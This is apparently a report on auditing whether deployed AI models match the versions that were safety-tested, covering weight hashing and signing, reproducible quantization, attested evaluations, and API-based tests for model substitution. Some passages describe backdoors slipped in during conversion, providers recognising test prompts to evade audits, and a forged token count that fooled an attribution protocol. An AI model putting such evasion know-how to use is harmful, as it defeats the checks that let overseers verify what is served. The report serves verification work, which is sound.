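A physical configuration audit (PCA) of a model release could work much like the defense audit of software, which compares the delivered files with a list. The evaluators record which files they tested, the operations team records which files its servers loaded, and the auditors compare the two records. The comparison takes seconds, but it is much harder to establish that each record describes the files actually in use.

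### From weight files to one signed value

Developers split a large model's weights into many files, called shards. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) notes that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, recommends shards of about 20 GB. To identify the model, a program reads each shard in full and computes its hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long whatever the size of the file. Nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same hash.

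The program then writes a manifest that pairs each file's name with its hash. For Heron 2, the invented model from the sample manifest, part of it might look like this.

| File | Hash |
|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 of 3 | 4e0b…a716 |
| Weights, part 2 of 3 | d93c…05fe |
| Weights, part 3 of 3 | 08b1…c24d |
| Configuration file (the network's layout) | a65f…7e30 |

Hashing the text of this list gives a single root value, 7c41…e09b, which is the hash listed for Heron 2's weights in the sample manifest. If someone alters part 2, its hash changes, which changes the list and therefore the root. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same terabyte of weights by comparing this one short value. The program must put the list into a fixed order and format before hashing it, because otherwise a swapped line or an extra space would change the root.

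*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), suggests hashing portions of each file in very large models so that many processors can work at once. If one processor core hashes 2 GB a second, it needs more than eight minutes for a terabyte, while fifty cores need about ten seconds, as long as the disks can supply data fast enough. The evaluated and served files have to be split in the same places, or their hashes will differ even if the weights are identical.

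Next, the developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this list. One signature covers all the files. Red Hat points out that if the developer signed each file separately, a user could combine signed files that were never meant to work together, such as August's weights and September's tokenizer, and every file would pass the signature check.

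To check a server, a program verifies the signature, reads the expected hashes from the manifest, hashes the files on the server's disk and compares the two sets. Red Hat demonstrates this with a small IBM model, Granite 3.2 2B. The signed model passes, but deleting its configuration file makes the check fail, even though the weights are unchanged. CoSAI recommends running the check right after download and again just before the server loads the files into memory, since someone could alter them in between.

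Auditors should also read the list of files excluded from the manifest. Most of these tools rely on an open-source library, documented in Sigstore's *model_signing*, that lets the signer leave files out. That makes sense for a README, but a signer could also leave out a settings file by mistake.

A developer may run a model on thousands of servers, and only some of them may have the wrong files. Suppose 20 of 2,000 servers still hold last month's weights. An auditor who checks 100 servers at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and would need to check about 280 for a 95% chance. It is better for every server to run the check each time it loads the model. The auditor can then examine the logs and test a few machines directly to confirm the check works.

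### Who signs models today

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, formalised a common format for these signatures in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature stored in a separate file beside the model, so the weights don't have to be repackaged. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets, and the format works with most kinds of signing key.

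Adoption of model signing is still patchy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, but describes the work there as an experiment with a prototype. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still labelled the software "alpha". These efforts all concern models that people download. Customers of a hosted model such as Claude or ChatGPT receive no files to hash.

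Anyone who steals a signing key can use it to sign any file. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore recommends certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. The signer proves who they are by logging in to an account, and the signature goes into a public log. A rogue employee could still sign a model in the company's name, but the company can find the signature if it checks the log.

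To let an auditor compare the tested files with the served files, the developer would need to sign the files before the evaluations start. NVIDIA signs just before publication, which protects the customer from later tampering. CoSAI wants an additional signature as soon as the files exist, because an insider could alter them between training and publication. CoSAI also describes signed claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test. If evaluators signed their results together with the root value of the files they tested, an auditor could trace each score to exact files, which nobody could do with o1's system card.

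### What a matching hash shows

Matching hashes show that the server's disk held the same bytes as the signer's at the moment of the check. CoSAI warns that a signature does not by itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. The model's behaviour can also change while the weight hashes stay the same, and vice versa.

| Change | Weight hashes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One bit flips in one shard | One hash and the root change | Usually too little to notice |
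| Conversion to lower precision | All change | Slightly different, sometimes clearly worse |
| New system prompt | None change | Can change a great deal |
| Lower blocking threshold on a classifier | None change | More requests blocked |
| Fault in the serving compiler | None change | Occasional wrong output |

An auditor can't assume that converting a model to lower precision is harmless, or that it affects every evaluation equally. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, at 16 bits and at 4 bits per weight. The 16-bit version answered 58.9% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the 4-bit version answered 51.4%. The two versions also had different limits on input length, so precision may not explain the whole gap. They produced toxic answers at nearly the same rate, 2.6% at 16 bits and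 2.4% at 4 bits.

The Claude Fable 5.1 results showed that a system prompt can sharply change how often a model gives harmful answers without altering its weights. A PCA therefore has to hash the prompt, classifier and routing files as well as the weights, which takes little extra compute because these files are small.

### The record that links original and converted weights

If the evaluators test the original weights and the servers run converted ones, none of the hashes match. The developer can avoid the problem by evaluating the converted files. Otherwise, the auditors need a signed record of the conversion, with enough detail for someone to repeat it and get a bit-for-bit identical file.

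*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) sets out what such a record must contain. Liu and Tsai studied GGUF, a file format people use to run models on their own computers. For Heron 2, the equivalent record might read as follows.

| Entry | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Source weights | 7c41…e09b |
| Recipe | FP8 for most layers, 16-bit for the last; full list on file |
| Calibration data | Statistics file, hash e5a2…90cd |
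| Environment | Converter 3.1, compiler 6.2, x86 processor, floating-point settings on file |
| Other files | Tokenizer, hash b2d0…71ac |
| Output | 19fa…3d52 |

The environment belongs in the record because it can change the converted file. In GGUF's compressed formats, each block of weights shares a scale, and the file stores each weight as a short code. Multiplying the code by the scale gives roughly the original number. The converter searches for the best scale, and a tiny rounding difference can lead it to a different one. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice, which is enough to change the stored bytes. Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested. It worsened the model's text prediction by only 0.06%, but it is not the default.

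Few publishers record the full build environment for their model files. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 had usable files. None included this record, partly because the format has no field for it, and the publishers of only 19 stated which release of the conversion software they had used. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any file in the most common 4-bit format from the published information alone. After working out the compiler setting and the exact recipe, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on x86 processors and five of eight on ARM.

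Signing the converted file does not replace this record, because whoever converts the file could insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) and sign the result with a valid key. Only repeating the conversion from the original weights would expose the change.

An auditor who repeats a conversion and gets a nearly identical result could still miss tampering. Liu and Tsai show that untampered builds from different machines differ slightly, and in their tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among those differences. Their statistical check also completely missed a targeted edit to the embeddings, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers.

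An exact match doesn't rule out poisoned original weights or maliciously chosen calibration data, because an honest conversion would reproduce either problem. A frontier developer is still better placed to demonstrate a match than the volunteers who publish GGUF files. It usually controls both sets of weights and the machines that do the conversion, so it could fix every setting and repeat the conversion in front of an auditor.

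### Why nobody can rebuild a frontier model

For ordinary software, auditors can rebuild the program from its source code, as in a defense PCA. Open-source programmers do this routinely. Liu and Tsai report that over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when testers build them twice under deliberately different conditions.

Retraining a model to check its weights does not work, because two runs of the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*). One cause is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. During training, many chips add up their results in an order that depends on timing, and the tiny differences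 grow over millions of steps. A second run would also cost as much as the first, and outsiders would need the training data.

Anyone with access to both the tested and served files can hash them and compare the results. But a match doesn't show where the files came from. If an attacker planted a backdoor during training, the hashes will still match because the servers load the same compromised weights that the evaluators tested. Signatures don't help much either. Cesarano and Monperrus cite LiteLLM, a widely used package for connecting software to AI models. In early 2026, attackers got into its build system and published a backdoored release, which had valid signatures because the legitimate system had produced it.

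Cesarano and Monperrus suggest dividing the work into steps. Preparing the data, saving the weights in a standard format and converting them to lower precision can be made repeatable, so an auditor can check each step by comparing hashes. Only training then depends on testimony about how the developer did it.

The developer's own manifest is also only a claim. If it lists the hash 7c41…e09b for both the tested and the served weights, a program may have read both values from disk. But someone may instead have copied the second from the release ticket, assuming that the deployment had gone to plan, so the manifest could be wrong even if nobody lied. An auditor with access to the building can hash the files during the evaluation, keep the root value, and later hash the files on servers the auditor chooses. The auditor then relies on their own tools, but still depends on the developer to show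 them the servers that customers actually use.

### Evaluations inside sealed hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. In a process called remote attestation, the chip hashes the firmware and the program when the program starts, then signs the hashes with a secret key that stays inside the chip. An outsider can then compare the hashes with published values and check the signature with the vendor's public key.

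Schnabl and colleagues designed an evaluation around it, in which the developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other:

1. Both check the attestation. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions and code.
2. The program inside the TEE hashes what it receives, runs the test, and publishes a signed statement that ties the hash of the weights and the hash of the test to the score.
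3. To serve customers, the developer loads the model into another TEE, which stops if the hash of the weights differs from the one in the statement.
4. Customers receive a signed statement with each answer that links it to the audited model and its score.

The same kind of evidence therefore covers both the tested model and the served one. It would also reveal honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

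The prototype shows that this works on a small scale. Schnabl and colleagues ran 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit version on a graphics processor (GPU) without a TEE. They report that the system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but their own prices, $5.80 per 100,000 tokens inside the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, suggest a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for ordinary processors without a TEE, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens.

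Most of that cost comes from running without a GPU, since the TEE itself only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support TEEs, such as Nvidia's H100, but had not built that version. They also noted in 2025 that such hardware could not yet protect a model spread over several GPUs, which is how companies run very large models. Cesarano and Monperrus thought in 2026 that attestation was promising but did not yet exist at the scale of frontier training runs.

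A customer relying on an attested evaluation must still trust several things, including the chip vendor, which is Amazon in the prototype. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack TEEs, so the customer also needs to know whether the attested version has a known weakness. A developer could run the same audit on hardware from several vendors, so that each customer could accept whichever attestation they trust. But the weights and test questions would then leak if any vendor's system failed.

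The attestation also covers only what is inside the TEE. If the system prompt and the classifiers run elsewhere, the developer can change them without affecting the signed statement. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit a small 4-bit version in a TEE, serve the full model, and rely on an attested conversion to show that the audit of one is a valid approximation for the other. That attestation shows that one file came from the other but not that they behave alike, and the 7.5-point gap on MMLU is a reason to compare them directly.

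### Proof without trusted hardware

In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), Bluemke, Collins and colleagues imagined a user asking whether a model's predictions come "from the original audited model". They proposed a trusted registry of models and audits, with cryptographic evidence linking each prediction to an entry.

Zero-knowledge proofs are one way to provide that evidence. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Bluemke and colleagues give the example of a customer in a bar who has to show the barman her whole driver's licence. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that she is old enough to drink without revealing her date of birth.

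The developer would first publish a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without disclosing them, much as a hash does. With each answer, it would supply a proof that running the committed weights on the customer's question gives that answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights, and has to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, not a chip vendor.

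The obstacle is computing time, because creating the proof means converting the model's calculations into a form that a checker can verify, which takes the developer far more work than producing the answer. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own prototype. If it were a hundred times slower, a 300-token answer would take about four and a half hours.

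That rules out a proof for every chat message, but an audit may not need one. The developer could publish a commitment to its answers as it gives them, and the auditor could later pick a few hundred at random and demand proofs for those. Because the developer would not know which answers it would have to prove, serving a different model even occasionally would risk detection.

A proof does not show that the committed weights are the ones the evaluators tested. To establish that, someone has to compute the commitment from the evaluated files or run the evaluation itself with proofs. Like attestation, a proof covers only the calculation it describes, so a classifier or routing rule outside that calculation could still change what the customer sees.

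### Replicate's hashed versions

Replicate, a company that runs other developers' models for a fee, already gives customers an identifier for each deployment that is a hash of its contents, and old versions remain available under their own hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at the nine developers or the six other hosting companies they examined.

An evaluator who tests a model on Replicate can record its version hash and use it to run the same version months later. The hash changes whenever the contents change, so an evaluator can tell when earlier results came from a different version. The name deepseek-chat, by contrast, stayed the same while the model changed.

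Abraham and Bucknall conclude that evaluators can verify this way that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested. That holds if Replicate runs the version the hash refers to. A customer who sees only the identifier and the answers has no file to hash, and so relies on Replicate's system to run the version the identifier refers to. Without attestation or a proof, the customer can only compare the model's answers over time through the API.

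## What can outsiders establish without access to the files?

Customers, journalists and academic researchers can rarely hash a developer's files, but they can read what the developer publishes, send the model requests and study its answers. Two studies from 2026 examined whether the published documents connect a safety evaluation to the deployed model. Other researchers have built statistical tests that use only the model's answers.

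### What the documents reveal

For their Silent Updates Scorecard, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions, and seven hosting companies on four more. They used only public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access, and recorded a source for every score. The average developer earned 16.4 of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's service was partly closed to new users during the study, which made it harder to check.

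The answers to particular questions are more informative than the totals.

| What the developer discloses | How many do so |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| An identifier that always refers to the same snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each general name now points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
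| The exact snapshot evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| The snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of the 7 with a chatbot |
| A way to tie an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Most developers publish safety results and most publish version numbers, but they rarely connect the two. Anthropic earned the only partial pass, for its Claude Opus 4.7 card. No developer passed the test in the last row. An API response may include a model identifier, but the provider fills in that field, so it does not prove which weights, prompt or classifiers produced the answer.

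GPT-5 is among the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, family names that can refer to successive versions. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who calls that snapshot can't tell whether the published scores apply to it.

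One person scored all the developers, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but nobody scored the developers a second time independently. The paper also gives the number of developers that document changes in a version's behaviour as both three and four. A difference of a point or two between developers therefore means little. The zeros are more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before accepting them.

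*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers, seven developers and six hosts. To meet its full criterion, a provider had to give a versioned name for the evaluated model, identify the version being served in its API, and state clearly when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or narrows earlier safety claims. No provider did all three.

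The study also included four small tests on live services. One looked at answers that steer a user towards something safer without refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. Another compared services that offer DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within one service. The last repeated queries for 30 days with settings chosen to remove randomness. Behaviour could vary by type of response, host, language and date. Without a public link between the service and an evaluated version, nobody could tell what caused these variations.

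Both studies measure what developers disclose, not what they record internally. A zero on the scorecard means only that an outsider cannot check. OpenAI may well have a register that ties every GPT-5 score to a hash, and a developer with disorganized internal records could score well by publishing a clear changelog.

### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outsiders who test a model may also breach its terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine developers restrict independent testing in their terms. Cohere's explicitly forbid use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", even though Cohere earned the largest share of the points available to it on the scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking.

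So the count of six combines one outright ban with five clauses whose scope is unclear. An academic who publishes a test of Claude is not obviously building a competitor to it. There is little precedent. In the best-known case, from July 2025, Anthropic cut off an actual competitor, OpenAI, from Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But a researcher can't be sure of winning an argument about the wording, and losing access would end a long-running study. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for outsiders who test in good faith.

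Hosting companies can impose similar limits. Together AI, for example, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

### Why identical weights can give different answers

If a researcher asks a model the same question on Monday and on Friday and gets two different answers, that is weak evidence that the model changed, because the software picks tokens partly at random unless the temperature is 0.

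The randomness affects safety results too. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports tests of four open models on 876 harmful prompts, under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. The weights never changed, but 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a refusal under some settings and help under others. Judging a prompt by one response gave the same verdict as judging it by several 92.4% of the time, so the paper recommends at least three samples per prompt.

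Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness from a model's answers but not all of the variation. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. The chips may then add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from that choice. A provider may also send successive requests to different types of chip.

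For two weeks in August 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for its first token (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). The probabilities fluctuated around steady averages. A sound test therefore has to compare two large sets of answers and check whether the difference between them exceeds this ordinary variation.

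### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, designed such a test for services that host other companies' models. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, sends the same prompts to it and to the service several times each, and compares the answers. To measure how alike two answers are, the auditor lines them up and takes the share of positions where both have the same token. The test statistic is

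(average likeness among the trusted answers) + (average likeness among the service's answers) − 2 × (average likeness between the two sets).

If the same model produced both sets, answers should be as similar across the two sets as within each set, and the statistic should be close to zero. Suppose trusted answers match one another at 10% of positions on average, the service's answers match one another at 12%, and answers from different sets match at 9.5%. The statistic is then 0.10 + 0.12 − 2 × 0.095 = 0.03.

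To find out whether 0.03 could arise by chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the statistic, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value of 0.03 or more, the auditor concludes that the service and the trusted copy differ.

Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia, with ten answers of up to 50 tokens per passage. They made known changes to the models, such as lowering the precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-made). Their test had a median power, or chance of detecting a real change, of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

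It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps on Llama-3 8B, even when the training data were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. This could help auditors who suspect that a developer kept training a model after its safety tests, because they would not need to guess what the training was about.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) at nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted an endpoint as faithful if it matched Meta's weights at either full or 16-bit precision, and eleven failed. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. No audit cost more than a dollar. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. The researchers disclose this interest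 and say they showed the work to no host before publication.

These results are two years old, and a failure did not necessarily mean the model was worse. On a coding test, the statistic correlated only moderately with differences in accuracy.

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so they can only compare the service with itself at an earlier date. This test can show that the model has changed since March, for example, but not that the March version was the one in the system card. An evaluator with pre-release access, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, could create a reference by saving the model's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts during testing, then sending the same prompts to the public version and comparing the answers. The developer would have to offer both versions with the same system prompt, precision and settings, or the test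 would pick up those differences instead.

### When honest services differ

Hosts that run the right weights may still choose different temperatures, add their own system prompts or penalise repeated words. An auditor who treats every such difference as a sign of substitution will accuse honest companies, but allowing for all of them may let real substitutions go unnoticed.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how severe this trade-off is. The researchers allowed for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and simulated a service that answered 10% of its requests with a cheaper model. With 200 requests, neither an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test nor the rank-based uniformity test ever detected the substitution. The rank-based test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, draws one answer from the service and usually 100 from a trusted copy, then checks whether the service's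 answer ranks among them as chance would predict.

API-TAIL's own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature so that the batch as a whole looks typical, which corrects for most harmless differences, and then counts the answers that remain very surprising. At 10% substitution and 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with a false-alarm rate below 7% on 26 honest endpoints.

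The method has a serious weakness in detecting swaps between versions of the same model. In one of those settings, under conditions that resemble ordinary use, it detected an older Qwen model substituted for a newer one of the same size only 7% of the time at 25% substitution, and never at lower rates. This result probably matters most here, because a tested checkpoint and a released one are more like consecutive versions of one model than like two unrelated models. The researchers also work for the company that developed the method, used adapted versions of the competing tests, and classified endpoints as honest partly from what the hosts advertised.

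### Monitoring a service over time

An auditor can get much more information from each request if the service returns log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues request a single token in reply to "x" several times, average each candidate token's log probability, and repeat the process later. If three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first round and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.11 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, and the test statistic is their average, 0.06. The auditor then shuffles the samples, as in Gao and colleagues' test, to see whether 0.06 is unusual.

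On five small open models, this method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. However, the method requires log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

At the usual 5% significance level, an hourly test of a service that never changes would raise about 438 false alarms a year (5% of 8,760 hours). Chauvin and colleagues therefore reported a change only when the statistic was more than 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but with such a strict threshold they could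 have missed a small change.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs only ordinary text. It sends 800 short requests at regular intervals, converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning, and compares the results with a baseline. To limit false alarms, it accumulates evidence over successive rounds. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and lower precision at the next hourly check. It needed 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

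These monitors probably miss most changes to safeguards. A classifier that blocks questions about nerve agents is unlikely to react to a prompt of just the letter "x". Claude Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, so harmless test prompts would never reach that older model. To check the safeguards, an outsider would have to send harmful requests regularly, which may break the provider's usage policy.

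A provider could also cheat by recognising the test prompts and answering only those with the right model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which tests relays that resell access to other companies' models, combines evidence from many different prompts in case a relay recognises some of them. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught cheating this way would embarrass a provider more than an undisclosed update would. That is plausible for a large company but less so for an anonymous reseller. A provider can also block a test unintentionally. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

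### Identifying a model that nobody has named

Sometimes the question is which model a service runs at all. On 20 August 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer named. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, applied a protocol with four stages:

- Stage 0 recovers the specifications the service declared at launch from archived web pages.
- Stage 1 looks for models in the public catalogue with matching specifications. The maximum input and output lengths reduced 422 models to six.
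- Stage 2 compares tokenizers.
- Stage 3 checks behaviour, such as the handling of images, to support or undermine the earlier results.

Stage 2 compares the token counts that services report for each request, which include any hidden system prompt. If two services share a tokenizer, the gap between their counts for the same request depends only on their hidden prompts, so it stays the same however long the request is. Ox Alpha's count was 75 higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on short questions and on long texts in Chinese and English. The gap with an unrelated model, step-3.7-flash, was also 75 on short questions, but it ranged from 69 to 77 on a fuller set of prompts. Two more unrelated models, hy3 and kimi-k3, also had constant or nearly constant gaps on short questions but not on the fuller set. Short questions alone would therefore have left four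 candidate model families.

By 23 August, Xi's measurements pointed to the GLM-5.3 line. Three days later, Zhipu confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had not predicted the Flash variant and had not published a dated prediction, so readers must rely on Xi's logs for the timing. Xi also checked ten earlier anonymous releases whose identities were known. Seven had declared specifications that matched the official ones exactly, two differed by about 0.1%, and one matched in part. This suggests launch listings are mostly accurate, but the check did not test whether the protocol could have identified those models while they were anonymous.

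The protocol sensibly allows an auditor to conclude "cannot attribute", but it can be fooled. When Xi forged the token counts to make a Kimi model appear to share GLM's tokenizer, Stage 2 accepted the forgery, and only the model's statements about its own identity exposed it.

The protocol's main limitation for a configuration audit is its low resolution. It cannot detect changes in precision, software or hardware, because these leave the token counts unchanged. Two checkpoints from one training run would normally share a tokenizer and the same declared limits, so the protocol would almost certainly not have distinguished the o1 checkpoint that OpenAI tested for catastrophic risks from the one it released.

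### What a detected difference leaves open

Tests for change can detect very small differences, but they do not identify the cause. New weights, a converted weight file, an edited system prompt and a different chip can all shift the answers in similar ways. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate these causes, arguing that any of them could affect users.

Outsiders can occasionally tell what changed from the pattern of results. On one endpoint run by the company Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which probably indicates a superficial change to the tokenizer. More often, only the provider can explain the change. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change in Kimi K2 at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A month earlier, the monitor had flagged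 the same model at another host, DeepInfra, on nearly every check. The monitor's results don't show whether DeepInfra was constantly changing its service or spreading requests across mixed hardware the whole time.

The size of the signal is also a poor guide to how much a change matters for safety. Replacing a chip may trigger an alarm without affecting any refusals. Fine-tuning is a common way to change what a model refuses, but LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, was hard to detect with all three methods that Chauvin and colleagues compared.

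Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help either. An unreviewed forum post, *the name is not the model*, compares two routes to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro that reported the same dated version. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the author's system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of the service may have added it, and the person sending the requests can't tell which.

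An outsider who detects a change has to ask the provider what happened. When Chauvin and colleagues asked in mid-2025, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

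## How do defense, aviation and medical-device rules decide which changes need new evidence?

When a product changes, someone has to judge whether the old test results still apply. Repeating every test after every change to a missile or an airliner would be far too expensive, so defense buyers, aviation regulators and medical-device regulators have rules that separate changes needing fresh approval from those a company can make without it.

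### Defense: Class I and Class II changes

A contractor that wants to alter a design under government control submits an engineering change proposal. In its 2001 handbook, the Department of Defense sorts these proposals into two classes. A proposal is Class I if it

- alters a physical or functional requirement in the functional or allocated baseline
- alters any approved baseline document and also affects cost, warranties or contract milestones
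- alters the product baseline and also affects, for example, safety, compatibility, interchangeability or training, or means refitting units already delivered.

Any other change to documents under government control is Class II.

The contractor normally assigns the class. A Class I proposal goes to the government's configuration control board, where the programme manager decides with advice from specialists in fields such as engineering, logistics and training. The contractor normally can't start work until the government has modified the contract. For a Class II change, a local representative of the government usually checks only that the contractor chose the right class. If the representative disagrees, the contractor has to drop the proposal or reclassify it as Class I. In many contracts, the department has delegated even this check to the contractor.

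The class determines who approves a change, but not how much testing it needs. The contractor attaches as much test data and analysis to the proposal as it thinks necessary.

The nitrile seal from the refinery's pump shows how much depends on the contractor's own judgement. If the refinery controls the drawing, the new seal alters the product baseline and affects safety, so it is Class I. If the refinery controls only the performance requirement, the supplier controls the drawing and must decide whether nitrile affects the promised performance. A supplier that wrongly believes nitrile can take the heat will decide that it doesn't, and won't submit a change proposal to the refinery.

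Later standards call the two classes major and minor. EIA-649-1 uses these words without defining a major change, but the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Tailoring of EIA-649-1* (2015) defines one for the Air Force's space programmes. It classifies any change that affects an approved baseline as major and limits minor changes to administrative or documentation corrections. A harmless new screw could be Class II under the 2001 handbook, but it would be major under this definition if it appears in the product baseline. The stricter rule creates more paperwork, but applying it takes much less foresight about a change's effects.

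### Aviation: minor, major, significant

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. Under section 21.93 of the federal aviation rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a later change to the design is minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major.

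For a major change, the company must give the FAA supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has done so. It can get a minor change approved by a method the FAA accepts before sending in any data. Companies and the regulator have long disagreed about which changes count as major. When the FAA drafted new guidance on this in 2009, a trade association for parts makers complained that the draft "appeared to introduce more uncertainty", according to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010).

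A second test determines which edition of the safety rules applies. By default, a changed aircraft must meet the current rules in the areas that the change affects. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the company may use older rules. A change is automatically significant if it departs from the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change alongside all relevant earlier ones, so a company can't avoid the test by making a large change in small steps.

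A company needs a new type certificate when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch, under a rule reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA's guidance on this threshold concentrated on large structural changes and did not treat software changes as substantial. The review was written by a panel of American and foreign experts that the FAA convened after two 737 MAX crashes.

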